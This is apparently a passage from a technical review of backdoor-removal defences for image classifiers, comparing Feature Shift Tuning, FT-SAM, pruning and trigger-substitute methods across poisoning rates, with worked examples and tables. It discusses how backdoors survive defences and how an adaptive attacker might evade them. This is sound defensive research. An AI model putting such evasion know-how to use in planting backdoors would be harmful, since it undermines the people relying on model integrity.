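Without the penalty, the clean airplane would pull the classifier back towards w_ori, but the penalty turns the classifier further away and makes the airplane's lead slightly negative. The extractor then has to change the airplane's features to raise the lead. The gradient of the loss with respect to those features is −0.5 × (5, 0) = (−2.5, 0), so training increases the feature that the new classifier relies on. If the features could move freely at the same learning rate, they would go from (0, 1) to (1.25, 1), for a lead of about 6.1.

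The penalty also keeps the training signal from fading. FST can come to rest only where the gradients balance, which for each class k means

(1/N) Σ_i (y_ik − p_ik) φ(x_i) = αw_ori,k + μw_k,

where μ is a constant that comes from the norm constraint. If the network fitted every clean image perfectly, the left side would be zero. But the right side can be zero for all classes only if w equals w_ori or −w_ori. At any other resting point some leftover error remains, so clean images keep changing the extractor.

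FST's success therefore fits both explanations of why ordinary fine-tuning fails, overlapping features and too little remaining error on clean images.

### The old classifier as a stand-in for the trigger

The most direct way to separate triggered images from clean ones would be to push their features apart, but the defender has no triggered images. Min and colleagues suggest that the old classifier's weights are a good proxy for the features the network has learned. They give little argument for this, but the way training builds the weights supports it.

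Apart from the initial weights and weight decay, the update rule for the classifier makes the old weights for the target class t a long sum,

w_ori,t ≈ Σ_i c_i φ(x_i),

where φ(x_i) stands for the features at the time of each step and c_i is positive only for images labelled t. In a dirty-label attack, the triggered trucks have the label "airplane", so their features enter this sum with a positive sign, alongside those of clean airplanes. Turning w_t away from w_ori,t turns it away from both.

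Better evidence comes from a defence that uses the old weights differently. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, look for the smallest shift that, added to the features of every clean image, makes the network assign them all to class k. They show that this shift has the form

s_k = Σ_{j≠k} λ_j (w_k − w_j), with every λ_j ≥ 0,

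so it is built entirely from the weights of the backdoored classifier, and the clean images only determine the coefficients λ_j. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the shift for the target class correlated strongly with the change in features that the real trigger caused. The old classifier evidently does contain information about the trigger's direction, at least at a poisoning rate of 10%, the standard setting in these experiments.

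The penalty can also affect a backdoor that linear probing cannot remove because it uses a feature absent from clean images. FST replaces the classifier's weight on that feature with a random one, and only the penalty then determines the weight's sign. If the feature used to raise the score for "airplane", it gradually comes to lower it.

However, the proxy is not specific to the backdoor, because the penalty covers the weights of all ten classes and most of what they contain is unrelated to the trigger. Training on the clean images has to restore any useful information the network loses.

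### Whether triggered features follow the clean ones

In the two-dimensional example, suppose a triggered truck has the same features as the clean airplane, (0, 1). If the truck's features stay there while the airplane's move to (1.25, 1), the truck's "airplane" lead is −0.16 and the network classifies it as a truck. If the truck's features move with the airplane's, its lead is 6.1 and the backdoor still works.

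What decides this is how much of the extractor the two images share. For a small step on a single clean image x, the features of a triggered image x′ change by approximately

Δφ(x′) ≈ −η J(x′) J(x)ᵀ g,

where J(x) contains the derivatives of the features of x with respect to the extractor's weights, and g is the gradient of the clean loss for φ(x). If J(x′) is close to J(x), both images move in the same way. Two images can have identical features but very different derivatives, because they may reach those features through different filters.

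Some filters may detect only the trigger, with their output joining the airplane features near the last layer. Clean images would not activate those filters, so fine-tuning would barely change their outgoing connections, and the features of triggered trucks would stay in place when those of airplanes move. But if the trigger activates middle-layer filters that also respond to real airplanes, all later layers treat the two alike, and the features of triggered trucks move too. Min and colleagues do not measure which case applies.

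FST's objective can be low even when the backdoor remains intact. A network's output stays the same if its neurons are reordered together with the weights attached to them. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang et al., 2025) builds a defence on this property. Suppose the old classifier has the weights (4, −3), and we swap the two features and the two weights. Every score stays the same on both clean and triggered images, so the clean loss is unchanged and the backdoor works as well as before. But the new weights are (−3, 4), and their inner product with the old ones has fallen from 25 to −24, close to the lowest possible value of −25.

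Eighty small steps are unlikely to swap neurons this neatly, but the example proves that the objective can be low while the backdoor remains. If FST removes the backdoor, it must do so partly because of the path that training takes from the backdoored network.

Min and colleagues show t-SNE plots of the Blended network at a 1% poisoning rate and of an Adaptive-Blend network. In both, triggered images form their own group after FST, which is evidence that the features separate. As with FE-tuning, the plots confirm the result but don't explain it.

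### Results across poisoning rates

FST removed the backdoors on CIFAR-10 at every poisoning rate that Min and colleagues tested. The table gives the ASR after tuning, for ResNet-18.

| Attack | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.30% | 0.00% |
| Blended | 0.06% | 0.19% | 3.07% | 0.34% | 0.23% | 3.33% |
| WaNet | 0.78% | 0.51% | 0.26% | 0.14% | 0.19% | 0.71% |
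| SSBA | 0.04% | 0.56% | 0.27% | 0.39% | 0.23% | 0.11% |
| SIG | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.02% | impossible above 10% | impossible | impossible |
| LC | 1.71% | 0.30% | 0.68% | impossible above 10% | impossible | impossible |

After Feature Shift Tuning, the highest ASR at any poisoning rate was 3.33%. Across the three lower rates and Adaptive-Blend, the ASR averaged 0.52%, compared with 87.81% before tuning, 43.90% after FT-init and 11.75% after FE-tuning. The difference between high and low poisoning rates disappeared. Averaged over the six attacks, the ASR was 0.7% at a rate of 5%, 0.3% at 1% and 0.4% at 0.5%.

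Some of these ASRs are lower than we would expect from a network unaffected by the trigger. After FST, the BadNets network at a 0.5% poisoning rate had a clean accuracy of 93.6%. If its errors were spread evenly, it would classify about 64 of the 9,000 test images from other classes (0.7%) as airplanes. With the trigger added to those images, it classified only about two as airplanes. The trigger therefore probably still affects the network, so a low ASR alone doesn't show that the network no longer detects it. The trigger now seems to lower the score of the target class, which is what we would expect if the penalty had reversed the sign of the old weights.

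#### Traffic signs

On GTSRB, FST was the only one of the three methods that worked reliably. The table averages each attack's ASR over poisoning rates of 5%, 1% and 0.5%, with two exceptions. The rates for SIG were 0.4%, 0.25% and 0.15%, and Min and colleagues ran Adaptive-Blend only at 0.3%.

| Attack | No defence | FE-tuning | FT-init | FST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 2.8% | 77.8% | 0.0% |
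| Blended | 94.3% | 88.9% | 94.2% | 1.1% |
| WaNet | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| SSBA | 93.2% | 76.1% | 80.3% | 0.0% |
| SIG | 59.1% | 48.6% | 80.2% | 0.8% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 92.4% | 51.7% | 69.5% | 0.7% |

The average ASR over all 16 cases was 43.87% after FE-tuning, 67.04% after FT-init and 0.41% after FST. At poisoning rates between 10% and 30%, the ASR after FST was at most 0.03%.

These results count against the idea that moving the features is enough to remove a backdoor. FE-tuning forces the features of clean signs to change, yet the Blended and SSBA backdoors mostly survived, so the triggered features must have moved with those of the target class. FT-init even made SIG more effective at all three poisoning rates, for example raising its ASR from 64% to 93% at 0.4%.

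The comparison also favours FST because Min and colleagues ran FE-tuning and FT-init for 100 passes but FST for only 15. The ASR of the two simpler methods rose as tuning continued, so stopping them earlier would have made the gap smaller. The ASR of FST stayed low throughout its run.

#### Attacks that reduce the separation

FST also worked against the two adaptive attacks by Qi and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the ASR of Adaptive-Blend from 83.03% to 1.37%.

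For Adaptive-Patch, more of the backdoor survived FST as the number of correctly labelled triggered images grew. With 150, 300 and 450 such images, FST reduced the ASR from 97% to 0.3%, from 61% to 2.2% and from 54% to 5.4%, so the surviving share rose from 0.3% to 10%. Adding these images also weakened the attack before FST. Three measurements are too few to establish a trend, but they are consistent with the idea that overlap protects a backdoor.

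In another test, the attacker controls the training and uses a second network trained to distinguish triggered features from clean ones. The backdoored network learns to make the two indistinguishable. Min and colleagues wrote their own version of this attack because its inventors had released no code. They used a patch or a blended picture as the trigger, with poisoning rates between 0.5% and 5%. The ASR was between 59% and 99.5% before FST and at most 0.73% afterward.

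Min and colleagues describe attacks that suppress the separation between clean and triggered features as strong adaptive attacks on FST, but these attacks target defences that search for separate clusters. A harder test would use an attacker who knows about FST, simulates its reset and penalty during training, and rewards the network when triggered features follow the clean ones. Abad and colleagues found tests against an attacker who knows the defence in only about 58% of the papers they reviewed in this field.

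### The penalty, the norm and the network

To test how much the penalty matters, Min and colleagues varied α for BadNets and Blended at poisoning rates of 5% and 1%. As α rose from 0 to 0.1, the ASR fell quickly to below 5%. At higher values it stayed below 4%, and clean accuracy fell by less than 1.5 points. The reset and the norm constraint still apply at α = 0, so on CIFAR-10 those two parts were not enough without the penalty.

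The norm constraint mainly reduced the number of passes tuning needed, especially to regain clean accuracy, and also made tuning more stable. The other tuning defences in the comparison took 100 passes on CIFAR-10, while FST needed far fewer to bring the ASR of four attacks below 5%.

FST also needs few images. When Min and colleagues cut the tuning set from 1,000 images to 50, or five per class, the overall ASR stayed below 2%. They credit the norm constraint for this too, because it narrows the range of weights that training can reach.

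The network matters more than the size of the tuning set. VGG19-BN, an older convolutional network, ends in several linear layers instead of one, and FST failed when the penalty covered only the last of them. Min and colleagues then extended it to all of them:

α Σ_l ⟨w_l, w_l,ori⟩,

with one term for each linear layer l. This worked much better, without a further loss of clean accuracy.

The failure fits the concern that triggered features follow the clean ones. If the penalty changes only the last layer, the linear layer before it can rearrange its outputs to suit the new weights. This rearranges the features of triggered and clean images in the same way, so the earlier layers, which may have learned to give triggered trucks the features of airplanes, hardly need to change. ResNet-18 has no such layer between its convolutional part and its classifier. This explanation is an interpretation,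 since Min and colleagues only note the classifier's structure as a possible reason.

FST leaves more of the backdoor on larger or different networks than on ResNet-18. The table shows the ASR for LC at each rate, and then the averages over all attacks.

| Network | LC at 5% | LC at 1% | LC at 0.5% | Average ASR | Clean accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.68% | 0.30% | 1.71% | 0.52% | 94.1%, 93.1% |
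| ResNet-50 | 3.81% | 1.51% | 17.22% | 2.68% | 93.8%, 92.4% |
| DenseNet-161 | 3.67% | 2.52% | 13.68% | 2.72% | 89.0%, 86.7% |
| VGG19-BN, all linear layers | 0.10% | 0.88% | 13.09% | 6.18% | 91.5%, 87.2% |

After FST, LC was still hardest to remove at the lowest poisoning rate in all four networks, so the original pattern partly remains. Other attacks do not show it consistently. On ResNet-50, for instance, Blended still succeeded 6.3% of the time after FST at a 1% poisoning rate, but only 0.3% of the time at a 0.5% rate.

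The clearest failure was also on VGG19-BN, where FST only reduced Adaptive-Blend's ASR from 67% to 45%. This is hard to see in the average ASR because many of the other backdoors were almost gone. The network lost 4.4 points of clean accuracy on average, more than four times as much as ResNet-18.

### Pretrained networks

For CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, Min and colleagues used a Swin Transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They planted the backdoors by training it for another ten passes over poisoned data, and gave the defender 5% of the training set. The table averages the results over the successful attacks, at poisoning rates of 5%, 1% and 0.5%.

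| Method | Tiny ImageNet: ASR | Tiny ImageNet: clean accuracy | CIFAR-100: ASR | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.41% | 85.22% | 87.40% | 85.44% |
| FE-tuning | 0.01% | 71.51% | 0.33% | 72.26% |
| FT-init | 1.90% | 80.38% | 0.38% | 80.25% |
| FST | 0.19% | 79.67% | 0.34% | 80.01% |

(The average ASR that Min and colleagues print for FE-tuning on CIFAR-100 is 32.56%, but the nine results it summarises average 0.33%.)

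FT-init did almost as well as FST here and kept slightly more accuracy. Most of its higher ASR on Tiny ImageNet comes from BadNets at a 5% poisoning rate, where its ASR was 15%. Against the same attack, its ASR was 1.2% at a 1% poisoning rate and 0.03% at 0.5%. The simple reset worked better at 0.5% than at 5%, whereas it should have worked worse if low poisoning rates made features overlap in this network.

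The settings suggest the penalty did very little in these experiments. Min and colleagues lowered both α and the learning rate to 0.001, so the penalty moved w by only a millionth of w_ori at each step. On Tiny ImageNet, 15 passes through 5,000 images in batches of 32 come to about 2,400 steps. If the momentum was the same as on CIFAR-10, the penalty moved the classifier by a total of about 2% of the length of w_ori, compared with 160% on CIFAR-10. The backdoors must therefore have been removed mainly by the reset and the retraining that followed.

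One possible reason is that the attacker started from a pretrained network. The extractor had learned most of its features from clean ImageNet pictures, and the attacker then trained it only briefly at a low learning rate. The backdoor may therefore have depended more on the classifier than it would in a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on poisoned data. Min and colleagues did not run a test of this, such as linear probing on a freshly reset classifier.

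FST also loses much more clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 (5.4 points) and Tiny ImageNet (5.5) than on the small datasets, CIFAR-10 (about 1.0) and GTSRB (1.2). FT-init, which has no penalty term, still lost 4.8 points on Tiny ImageNet, so most of the loss probably comes from discarding a classifier trained on about 475 images per class and training a new one on 25. Min and colleagues acknowledge the loss in large models and suggest that future methods should protect pretrained features better.

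FST also requires labels. Peng and colleagues object that it applies only to supervised learning, whereas many users now download an encoder trained without labels and add their own classifier. Such an encoder comes without a classifier, so there are no old classifier weights for FST to move away from.

### An independent test

FST did much worse when Iwahana and colleagues tested it as a competitor to their own defence. They used ResNet-18 with a 10% poisoning rate and gave the defender 5% of the training data. This should have been an easy setting, since Min and colleagues had found that even linear probing removes backdoors on CIFAR-10 at that poisoning rate. The table compares the ASR after FST in the two studies.

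| Attack | CIFAR-10: Min and colleagues | CIFAR-10: Iwahana and colleagues | GTSRB: Min and colleagues | GTSRB: Iwahana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.01% | 100% | 0.03% | 100% |
| Blended | 0.34% | 36.19% | 0.00% | 17.73% |
| WaNet | 0.14% | 2.23% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| SSBA | 0.39% | not tested | 0.02% | not tested |
| Trojan | not tested | 80.29% | not tested | 95.40% |
| Input-aware | not tested | 0.98% | not tested | 0.00% |
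| LIRA | not tested | 19.88% | not tested | 0.01% |

The LIRA attack learns a barely visible trigger while it trains the network. Iwahana and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 39.93% on CIFAR-10 and 35.53% on GTSRB across their six attacks. The two studies agree on WaNet but reach opposite conclusions on BadNets.

On CIFAR-10, FST may have changed the networks too little to remove the backdoors. Clean accuracy fell by 0.3 points on average, compared with 0.8 points for BadNets and 1.3 for Blended in the original experiments at the same rate. That cannot be the whole explanation, because on GTSRB clean accuracy fell by 4.6 points and the BadNets backdoor still worked every time.

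The BadNets backdoor in this study also seems to have been unusually persistent. Fine-Pruning, which includes a fine-tuning step, left its ASR at 100% on both datasets, but the method of Iwahana and colleagues reduced it to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on GTSRB. The tuning images may have mattered too. Unlike Min and colleagues, Iwahana and colleagues describe theirs as part of the training data. After a reset, a network that has already trained on the tuning images can probably fit them again with smaller changes to its features.

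A complete failure against BadNets is surprising, however FST works. At a high poisoning rate, the trigger should have its own features, and the loss on clean images doesn't stop the penalty from changing the classifier's weights on those features. Either the two studies ran FST differently, or the trigger's features followed the clean ones in only one of them. The published ASRs aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

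Because of this disagreement, the choice of settings matters in practice. Min and colleagues describe FST as insensitive to α, and their tests on CIFAR-10 support this for BadNets and Blended. But they used α = 0.2 on CIFAR-10, 0.1 on GTSRB and 0.001 with the Swin Transformer, a 200-fold range. A defender who has no triggered images can check clean accuracy after tuning but not the ASR, so they could not tell if α was too low. Abad and colleagues make the same complaint about backdoor defences in general, saying that most papers find their settings by experiment and offer no clear way to choose them for a new case. When they ran other defences with default settings on three datasets, the ASR remaining after most of the defences varied considerably between datasets.

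## Other defences that force larger changes, compared across poisoning rates

Feature Shift Tuning replaces the classifier and stops the new one from returning to the old weights. Other defences keep the classifier and force larger changes by looking for weights where the loss is flatter, deleting neurons, adding an artificial trigger to the clean images, or pushing the weights far from their starting point.

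### Flatter minima

Zhu and colleagues propose FT-SAM, which builds on a general training method called sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). SAM looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. If L is the loss on clean images and w stands for all the weights, FT-SAM solves

min_w max_ε L(w + ε), subject to ‖T⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ,

where ε is a temporary change to the weights, ρ limits its size, and T is a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values. Dividing by T turns ρ into a limit on relative changes, so large weights may change more than small ones. Each batch takes four steps:

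1. Compute the gradient g of the clean loss at w.
2. Find the temporary change that raises the loss most, which is approximately ε = ρT²g/‖Tg‖.
3. Compute the gradient again at w + ε.
4. Go back to w and use the second gradient for an ordinary update.

The formula in step 2 comes from substituting ε = Tu. The constraint then becomes ‖u‖ ≤ ρ, and the loss rises by about (Tg)·u, which is largest when u points along Tg. Suppose two weights are 4 and 0.5, both have a gradient of 0.1, and ρ is 0.1. The temporary change is then about 0.4 for the large weight and 0.006 for the small one, or about 10% and 1% of their values.

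Dividing by ‖Tg‖ matters most when the network already fits the clean images. If both gradients were 0.001 instead of 0.1, ε would be the same. FT-SAM therefore disturbs the network by a fixed amount even when the clean loss is nearly flat, and it computes the second gradient at a point where the network makes more mistakes. This restores some of the error that ordinary fine-tuning lacks.

FT-SAM focuses on large weights because Zhu and colleagues found that, in backdoored networks, the neurons whose activations changed most when they added the trigger also tended to have large weight norms. FT-SAM reduced the norms overall and changed the largest ones most, while plain fine-tuning hardly changed them. In their t-SNE plots, triggered images formed a cluster after plain fine-tuning but lay among the clean images after FT-SAM. This is consistent with the idea that removal requires separating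 triggered images from the target class, because a triggered truck that the network recognises as a truck should lie among clean trucks.

Scaling by weight size helps, but FT-SAM achieves most of its effect without it. At a 10% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues report an average ASR over ten attacks of 2.5% and a clean accuracy of 92.1% with the scaling, compared with 4.2% and 91.0% without it. A plain penalty on large weights, at the best of five strengths, gave an average ASR of 6.5% over six attacks and a clean accuracy of 89.9%. On the same six attacks, FT-SAM gave 3.1% and 92.4%. A penalty five times as strong reduced clean accuracy to below 50%.

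#### Natural gradients and Fisher information

Natural Gradient Fine-tuning (NGF), one of the defences that Min and colleagues tested, also aims for flatter minima. A natural-gradient update is

w ← w − ηF⁻¹∇L,

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the network's predictions respond to changes in the weights. Multiplying by its inverse enlarges the update in directions that hardly affect the predictions.

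A simplified example shows why this could help. Suppose two weights have gradients of 0.1 and 0.001, and F contains only their squares, 0.01 and 0.000001. Practical versions usually add a small constant to F, here 0.0001, to avoid dividing by near-zero numbers. An ordinary update moves the first weight 100 times as far as the second. The natural gradient is 0.1/0.0101 = 9.9 for the first and 0.001/0.000101 = 9.9 for the second, so both move equally far. Clean images can then change weights that they would otherwise barely affect. A weight with a gradient of exactly zero still does not move, so this method cannot change a neuron that is inactive on every clean image.

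Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues argue in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* that a backdoored network ends up in a sharper minimum because it has to learn two kinds of data at once. They measured sharpness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It was 20 for a clean network and 616 for one with a Trojan backdoor. Their defence adds a term that smooths the loss and another that protects the weights most important for clean images. A version that tunes only the singular values of each weight matrix is almost five times as fast.

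This account suggests that sharpness should be a weaker sign of a backdoor at low poisoning rates. The training loss is a weighted average of the losses on clean and poisoned data, so its Hessian is

H = (1 − r)H_c + rH_b,

where r is the poisoning rate and H_c and H_b are the Hessians of the two losses. For a given H_b, poisoned images contribute a tenth as much curvature at 1% as at 10%. The defender also has no poisoned images, and so can flatten only the clean loss. In addition, the Trojan network that Karim and colleagues measured had a clean accuracy of 89.6%, compared with 95.2% for the clean network. It therefore had more errors to correct than most of the networks on which plain fine-tuning fails.

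### Pruning neurons that are easy to disturb

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) deletes neurons instead of retraining them. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) compared one clean ResNet-18 with two backdoored ones. They multiplied each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, choosing δ and ξ within a fixed limit to raise the loss on clean images. The backdoored networks made more errors than the clean one and assigned most of the misclassified images to the target class, although none carried the trigger.

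For example, suppose that on a clean image the inputs of a backdoor neuron add up to 2 and its bias is −2.2. The total is negative, so the neuron outputs zero. If weights and biases can change by up to 40%, the total can rise to 1.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 2.2 = 1.48, which makes the neuron active. An inactive neuron gets no gradient in ordinary fine-tuning, but ANP starts its search from a random perturbation, which may already activate the neuron.

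ANP then gives each neuron a mask m between 0 and 1 and solves

min_m [α L(m⊙w, b) + (1 − α) max_{δ,ξ} L((m + δ)⊙w, (1 + ξ)⊙b)],

where b holds the biases and ⊙ multiplies each neuron's weights or bias by that neuron's number. The first term protects clean accuracy. The second lowers the masks of neurons that do the most damage when perturbed. At the end, ANP sets the weights of every neuron whose mask is below a threshold to zero.

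ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so ANP needs few images to learn the masks. With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, Wu and Wang reduced the average ASR of six attacks from 97.6% to 1.2%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points. Plain fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.02 reduced the ASR to 3.0% but lowered clean accuracy by 7.0 points.

The perturbation creates errors on clean images, so ANP does not depend on the network already making mistakes. A more serious problem for ANP is that the same neurons may both recognise airplanes and respond to the trigger, in which case deleting them also makes the network worse at recognising airplanes.

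### Substitutes for the trigger

Another way to make clean images useful is to add something that acts like the trigger. Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (I-BAU) looks for one small pattern δ that causes as many errors as possible when added to the clean images, then trains the network to classify the altered images correctly. In outline, it solves

min_w max_δ (1/N) Σ_i L(w; x_i + δ, y_i), with a limit on the size of δ.

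If δ resembles the trigger, I-BAU's altered images produce a large error and share features with triggered images. Ordinary clean images do neither, which is why they have so little effect. If δ instead causes errors in some unrelated way, the network becomes more robust but the backdoor may survive.

Searching for a pattern also becomes harder as images get larger. At a 10% poisoning rate, Zhu and colleagues found that I-BAU left an average ASR of 5.7% on CIFAR-10 but 60.5% on Tiny ImageNet, whose images have four times as many pixels. They suggest that the larger images may be the reason.

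Iwahana and colleagues avoid this search. They compute a shift from the old classifier's weights for the suspected target class and add it to the last hidden representation during fine-tuning. The shift needs no image pattern and should not depend on whether the trigger is a patch or a faint overlay. But if triggered images already have the features of clean airplanes, a shift towards "airplane" contains little that is specific to the trigger.

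### Distance from the starting weights

Wei and colleagues based their defence, Distance-Driven Detoxification, on their idea of a backdoor region around the starting weights. It pushes the weights away from their starting values while keeping the loss on clean data low. This addresses the finding that ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights in a useful direction but stops too soon.

Moving the weights a long way will not necessarily remove the backdoor, as the earlier example of swapped neurons showed. The defence therefore depends on the direction in which the weights move.

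Two-Stage Symmetry Connectivity, by Peng and colleagues, uses clean images to train a path of networks from the backdoored network to a copy with its neurons reordered, then takes a network from partway along the path. The backdoor works at both ends but need not work in between. For example, the midpoint between the weights (4, −3) and their reordered version (−3, 4) is (0.5, 0.5), which preserves little of either pattern. Training on clean images then has to restore the useful part of what was lost, but it does not directly restore the backdoor.

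### Results at poisoning rates of 5%, 1% and 0.5%

Min and colleagues ran four of these defences on the same backdoored networks, and each defence used 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. The original FT-SAM code was not yet public, so they wrote a simplified version, which they call "FT+SAM". The table averages the ASR over BadNets, Blended, WaNet, SSBA, SIG and LC. The accuracy column also includes Adaptive-Blend.

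| Defence | ASR at 5% | ASR at 1% | ASR at 0.5% | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 89.9% | 75.5% | 94.1% |
| FT+SAM | 11.5% | 14.5% | 36.9% | 92.1% |
| NGF | 13.0% | 14.3% | 15.4% | 91.1% |
| ANP | 2.4% | 1.8% | 20.2% | 90.6% |
| I-BAU | 30.1% | 10.2% | 24.7% | 91.3% |

FT+SAM left more than three times as much ASR at a 0.5% poisoning rate as at 5%, even though the attacks were weaker at 0.5% before the defence was applied. NGF became only slightly less effective as the rate fell, and I-BAU did worst at 5%. All three left a much higher average ASR than FST, which kept it below 1% at every rate.

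(Two averages that Min and colleagues print do not match their own results. They give I-BAU an average ASR of 54.46%, but the 19 rows average 21.35%. The standard deviation they print, 143.15, is impossible for percentages between 0 and 100, and one mistyped value of more than 600 would explain both numbers. Their claim that FST beats I-BAU by 32.16 points, averaged over CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, includes this error. The correct margin is about 16 points. They also print a clean accuracy of 90.07% for FT+SAM, whose rows average 92.07%.)

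The averages hide large differences between attacks. The next table lists the ASR that remained after each defence at poisoning rates of 5%, 1% and 0.5%, in that order. It omits WaNet, whose ASR was at most 1.6% after every defence.

| Attack | FT+SAM | NGF | ANP | I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.0%, 23.7%, 43.0% | 2.6%, 6.7%, 10.2% | 0.5%, 0.8%, 12.1% | 1.8%, 2.9%, 10.0% |
| Blended | 40.8%, 14.6%, 29.3% | 21.2%, 10.7%, 10.0% | 5.3%, 1.2%, 7.9% | 43.5%, 24.6%, 15.7% |
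| SSBA | 2.7%, 2.4%, 2.0% | 2.6%, 5.0%, 2.3% | 1.2%, 0.6%, 0.9% | 6.8%, 4.7%, 1.6% |
| SIG | 2.0%, 17.3%, 61.9% | 25.5%, 3.2%, 17.1% | 1.9%, 3.7%, 1.4% | 85.0%, 18.3%, 37.8% |
| LC | 19.3%, 27.9%, 84.4% | 25.0%, 59.1%, 52.0% | 4.8%, 4.2%, 98.2% | 42.3%, 10.3%, 81.9% |

For BadNets, the ASR remaining after each of the four defences rose every time the poisoning rate fell. This is the clearest sign that low rates also make a backdoor harder to remove by methods other than fine-tuning, because before any defence the attack worked on every triggered image at 1% and 0.5%, and on nearly every one at 5%.

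Blended does not follow this pattern. Its ASR after FT+SAM, NGF and I-BAU was lower at 0.5% poisoning than at 5%, and after ANP it was only slightly higher. A weaker attack cannot explain this, because Blended's ASR without any defence fell only from 99.8% to 92.5%. FT-init gave a similar result. If Blended's features overlap more with clean features as the poisoning rate falls, this did not make these defences less effective.

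All four defences left an ASR of more than 50% against LC at a 0.5% poisoning rate. This was the worst case for FT+SAM and ANP. NGF did worse only against LC at 1%, and I-BAU only against SIG at 5%.

Adaptive-Blend, which Qi and colleagues designed to make backdoor and clean features overlap, withstood some defences better than others. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, its ASR was 42% after FT+SAM and 29% after NGF, both higher than for ordinary Blended at 0.5%. Its ASR was 15% after I-BAU, about the same as for ordinary Blended, and 4% after ANP, which was lower. Overlap therefore seems to hinder retraining more than it hinders pruning, at least for this attack.

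ANP's good results are partly due to how Min and colleagues chose its pruning threshold. They tried thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9 and reported results that combined a low ASR with good clean accuracy. A real defender can't measure the ASR, so they couldn't choose the threshold this way. Even with this advantage, ANP failed against LC at a 0.5% poisoning rate. Against BadNets at the same rate, it reduced clean accuracy from 94.8% to 84.8% and still left an ASR of 12%.

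### Why two studies disagree about FT-SAM

Zhu and colleagues tested their original FT-SAM on CIFAR-10 at poisoning rates of 10%, 5% and 1%, with 2,500 clean images. The table compares their reported attack success rates (ASR) with the results for the simplified version.

| Attack | FT-SAM: 10%, 5%, 1% | FT+SAM: 5%, 1%, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.6%, 2.1%, 1.3% | 3.0%, 23.7%, 43.0% |
| Blended | 4.9%, 8.3%, 4.6% | 40.8%, 14.6%, 29.3% |
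| SSBA | 2.8%, 3.8%, 1.8% | 2.7%, 2.4%, 2.0% |
| SIG | 0.8%, 0.6%, 3.3% | 2.0%, 17.3%, 61.9% |
| WaNet | 1.0%, 0.8%, 0.8% | 1.5%, 1.1%, 0.7% |

Across all ten attacks that Zhu and colleagues tested, the average was 2.5% at a 10% poisoning rate, 3.9% at 5% and 3.2% at 1%. The poisoning rate therefore had almost no effect on the original method's results, at least down to 1%.

The attacks in that study were weaker than those of Min and colleagues. The study's BadNets trigger, a white square of three by three pixels, worked on 90% of triggered images at a 5% poisoning rate and 74% at 1%, whereas Min and colleagues' checkerboard worked on practically all of them. Its Blended attack mixed in the second picture at half the strength they used and reached 74% at 1%, compared with their 98%. A backdoor that the network has learned less well may also be easier to remove.

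The number of clean images probably matters less. When Zhu and colleagues gave FT-SAM only 500 images at a 10% poisoning rate, the average ASR was still 2.2%, though clean accuracy fell to 90.4%. They did not repeat this test at lower poisoning rates, where a small tuning set might matter more.

The simplified version may also differ from the original in ways that affect the result. Min and colleagues say that they replaced the optimiser in ordinary fine-tuning with SAM, but they don't say whether they kept the scaling by weight size. They found that ρ = 2, the original value for CIFAR-10, was too small to remove the backdoors, so they used 8. They probably kept the scaling, because without it Zhu and colleagues needed a ρ as low as 0.5 to preserve clean accuracy. The need for a larger ρ suggests that these backdoors were harder to remove. Choosing ρ is therefore as difficult for a real defender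 as choosing α in FST.

### How much of each backdoor survives

Besides FT-SAM, Zhu and colleagues ran several older defences on the same networks. The table gives the average ASR over ten attacks and, in brackets, the share of the original ASR that remained.

| Defence | 10% poisoning | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 92.6% | 75.6% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 23.7% (25%) | 55.6% (60%) | 54.6% (72%) |
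| ANP | 30.1% (31%) | 47.4% (51%) | 46.7% (62%) |
| Fine-Pruning | 21.7% (23%) | 29.5% (32%) | 29.7% (39%) |
| I-BAU | 5.7% (6%) | 11.2% (12%) | 19.9% (26%) |
| FT-SAM | 2.5% (3%) | 3.9% (4%) | 3.2% (4%) |

Neural Attention Distillation, ANP and Fine-Pruning left a larger share of each attack's original ASR at 1% poisoning than at 5%. The ASR after these defences hardly changed between the two rates, but the attacks were weaker at 1% before any defence was applied. For every defence except FT-SAM, the remaining share grew each time the poisoning rate fell. Low poisoning rates are therefore difficult for other defences as well as for plain fine-tuning.

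Part of the increase in ASR when the poisoning rate falls from 10% to 5% comes from the two clean-label attacks. With Neural Attention Distillation, the ASR rose from 7% to 83% for SIG and from 9% to 90% for CLA. At 10%, unlike at 5%, the networks had never seen an airplane without the trigger, so they had many errors on clean airplanes to correct. Without these two attacks, the average ASR still rose from 28% to 48%.

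The same study reports identical results for plain fine-tuning at 1% and 5% poisoning, in both clean accuracy and ASR for all ten attacks, so they can't be used to compare these two rates. This is almost certainly a copying error. The numbers probably belong to the 5% networks, because at 1% they would mean that fine-tuning raised the ASR of Blended from 74% to 84%.

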